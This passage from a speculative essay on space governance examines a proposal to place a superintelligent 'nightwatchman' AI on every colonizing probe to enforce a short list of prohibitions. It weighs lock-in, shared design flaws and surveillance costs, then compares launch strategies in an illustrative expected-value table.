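### A nightwatchman on every probe

A guard that travels with the probe would not have to wait for messages from Earth. In August 2026, Forethought proposed a guard called the nightwatchman, a superintelligent AI aboard every probe leaving the solar system that would enforce a short list of prohibitions. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's nightwatchman state, a government limited to enforcing contracts, protecting property and defending against outside attack.

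Forethought took the idea from a passing remark in the space governance supplement to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. The supplement suggests that people might enforce ownership of distant resources by requiring all colonizing probes to carry a "nightwatchman ASI" (artificial superintelligence), which would stop the colony from sending out probes to seize what belongs to others. This requirement would join the scenario's other rules for space, such as its bans on torture and slavery. The AI Futures Project lists the supplement under "Speculative Analysis", and the nightwatchman is one possible method in it rather than a worked-out policy.

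Forethought gives the guard more to do because of the distances involved. If an aggressor conquered a galaxy, neighbouring galaxies might not find out for millions of years, and might then prefer to strengthen their own defences rather than punish the aggressor. Even if defence is easier than attack in space, a single system could waste resources in a race to expand, trigger something like vacuum decay, or create suffering on an astronomical scale. Forethought thinks that, among billions of galaxies, some system would inevitably do at least one of these things. Punishment would come too late, so something in every system must prevent the harm.

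To enforce these restrictions, the nightwatchman would need to stay more powerful than anything else in its system. It would watch the growth of industry, inspect new superintelligent AIs, check how the colony used its computers, and stop any probe from leaving without a copy of the nightwatchman on board. This last rule matters most for self-copying probes, because every later generation would carry the same restrictions. Settlers who stopped caring about the mat's relatives in the next system could not simply build an unrestricted probe and send it there.

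The proposal doesn't remove the need to wait. Forethought says it "might entail delaying when probes are sent out", so that people can reflect before deciding the guard's design and rules. It adds that a longer delay may be desirable, lasting until technology is nearly mature and people know which dangers the guard must prevent. This might still be shorter than waiting for a settled theory of moral patienthood, because people need to agree only on a short list and can amend it later. Amendments would be slow, though. If settlements up to 1,000 light-years away all had a vote, collecting the votes and announcing the result would take at least 2,000 years.

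The list Forethought has in mind might not protect the mat. It covers property, the universe and potential victims of astronomical suffering, but the mat owns nothing and nobody knows whether it can suffer. In the main text, aliens appear only as a threat that colonies might pay taxes to defend against. A nightwatchman could therefore let settlers scrape the ocean floor, and even enforce their title to it. To protect the mat, people would have to add a prohibition, such as a ban on disturbing anything that might be alive. That would be easier to apply than a rule against suffering, which would require philosophical competence. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one of the scenario's authors conceded that such competence may be very difficult to achieve.

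Forethought's own first concern about the plan is lock-in. It thinks we are fortunate that no past government could fix a legal code forever, and it wants people to decide on any final code only after careful reflection. It defends the plan as involving close to the least lock-in that could avoid catastrophe. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* instead describes a guard that would watch over Earth, keep the peace, and stop any country that sent probes to colonize space it had claimed too early. Such a guard could enforce a moratorium. But changing its duties would require a consensus of the major powers, so any one of them could keep a bad rule in force long after the evidence counted against it.

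Forethought also worries about shared faults. If all the nightwatchmen were identical, one bug could affect every settled system at once. Using different designs would reduce that risk but make it more likely that at least one design was faulty. Suppose that there are 1,000 systems and that each design has a 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw. A single design used everywhere would have a 1 per cent chance of failing in all 1,000 systems. With 100 independent designs, each used in ten systems, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one fails, but the failures would probably affect only ten or 20 systems.

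Whether one guard design or several would be better depends on the danger. A single failure could start vacuum decay, so that danger favours one design, tested as thoroughly as possible. A failure to recognise mats would ruin only the systems where it happened, as long as the faulty guards didn't let unguarded probes escape, so that danger favours several designs. Forethought recognises the general trade-off but doesn't say how to settle it. A guard that had to prevent both dangers could not have the ideal design for each.

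The surveillance could also make life worse for the settlers. Forethought says it would probably oppose the plan if engineers can't guarantee that the AI will enforce only the narrow code. Stone's post quotes a milder idea from Jacob Watts, a monitoring system that would delete everything irrelevant and alert others instead of using force itself. An alert might come too late for the mat. If help had to come from 5 light-years away at a tenth of light speed, it would arrive 55 years after the alarm.

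To limit the loss of freedom, Forethought suggests that the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off after every reachable system had been settled, ideally once galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect one another, so that vacuum decay in one could not reach the rest. Forethought concedes that this arrangement would not prevent suffering. For the same reason, it would leave any surviving mats unprotected.

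The plan also fails if anyone launches a probe without a guard. Inspectors would have to check every departing craft, much as they would under a moratorium. But parties might accept the plan more readily than a ban, since they could still expand.

### How the options rank

The earlier payoff example allows a rough comparison. It assumed a 10 per cent chance that a region contains unnoticed moral patients. Expansion was worth +1 if the region had none and −5 if it had some. Launching now had an expected value of 0.40, compared with 0.50 for studying at home first and 0.75 for sending scouts first.

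Now add a restricted launch that goes only where the check finds no life. With the error rates suggested above, it keeps 80 per cent of the gain and 10 per cent of the harm, so it is worth

0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.67

If a rival has a 50 per cent chance of taking the region during any wait, and that outcome counts as zero, home study falls to 0.25 and scouts fall to 0.5 × 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.35. The 0.05 is subtracted in full because the civilization sends the scouts whether or not a rival takes the region. The two immediate launches keep their values, so the restricted launch has the highest value.

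If the check misses strange life and 80 per cent of the harm remains, the restricted launch is worth 0.72 − 0.40 = 0.32. That is less than launching everywhere, because the civilization gives up a fifth of the gain to prevent a fifth of the expected harm, which is smaller than the gain.

A civilization could also combine two options by taking the systems that pass the check, sending scouts to the rest, and leaving alone any that the scouts can't clear. The remaining fifth of the gain is worth 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The scouts have an 80 per cent chance of making it available, and sending them subtracts 0.05. Adding scouts therefore raises the value of the restricted launch by about 0.09 if there is no rival and about 0.02 if there is.

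| Option | No rival, good check | Rival, good check | No rival, poor check | Rival, poor check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch everywhere now | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Study at home first | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Send scouts first | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Restricted launch | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Restricted launch, scouts to the rest | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.34 |

These values are illustrative, but they show which assumptions matter. Sending scouts first beats the restricted launch only if the chance of a rival arriving during the wait is below 10 per cent. Even without a rival, it loses that lead if the scouts have less than a 64 per cent chance of finding the answer. The restricted launch beats launching everywhere only if the check removes more than about a third of the harm. The combined plan comes first whenever the check is good, though without a rival its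 lead over sending scouts first is too small to mean much.

Counting a rival's success as zero makes restraint look better than it is, because it ignores what the rival would do to the mat. If the rival would ruin every inhabited system it took, home study would be worth 0 and scouts 0.10. The restricted launch would fall to about 0.45, barely above launching everywhere, because it leaves the inhabited systems unguarded. A defended claim or a nightwatchman in every reserved system could restore up to about 0.22, minus the value of the resources used for guarding, if it could keep the rival out.

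Launching while the debate continues falls between launching now and waiting. Let *k* be the chance that all the probes obey an order to stop. If home study has its 20 per cent chance of finding the answer within the correction window, an unrestricted launch is worth 0.40 + 0.10*k*. If the probes are certain to obey, the launch is worth 0.50, the same as home study, and avoids the delay. If they never obey, it is worth 0.40 whatever the debate concludes.

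Launching everywhere ranks first only when a rival is likely and the check is poor, and that ranking depends on the 10 per cent chance of moral patients. At 20 per cent, launching everywhere would be worth −0.20 and the restricted launch with a poor check −0.16. Sending scouts first would still be worth 0.27, even with the rival, if the civilization stayed at home whenever the scouts found no answer.
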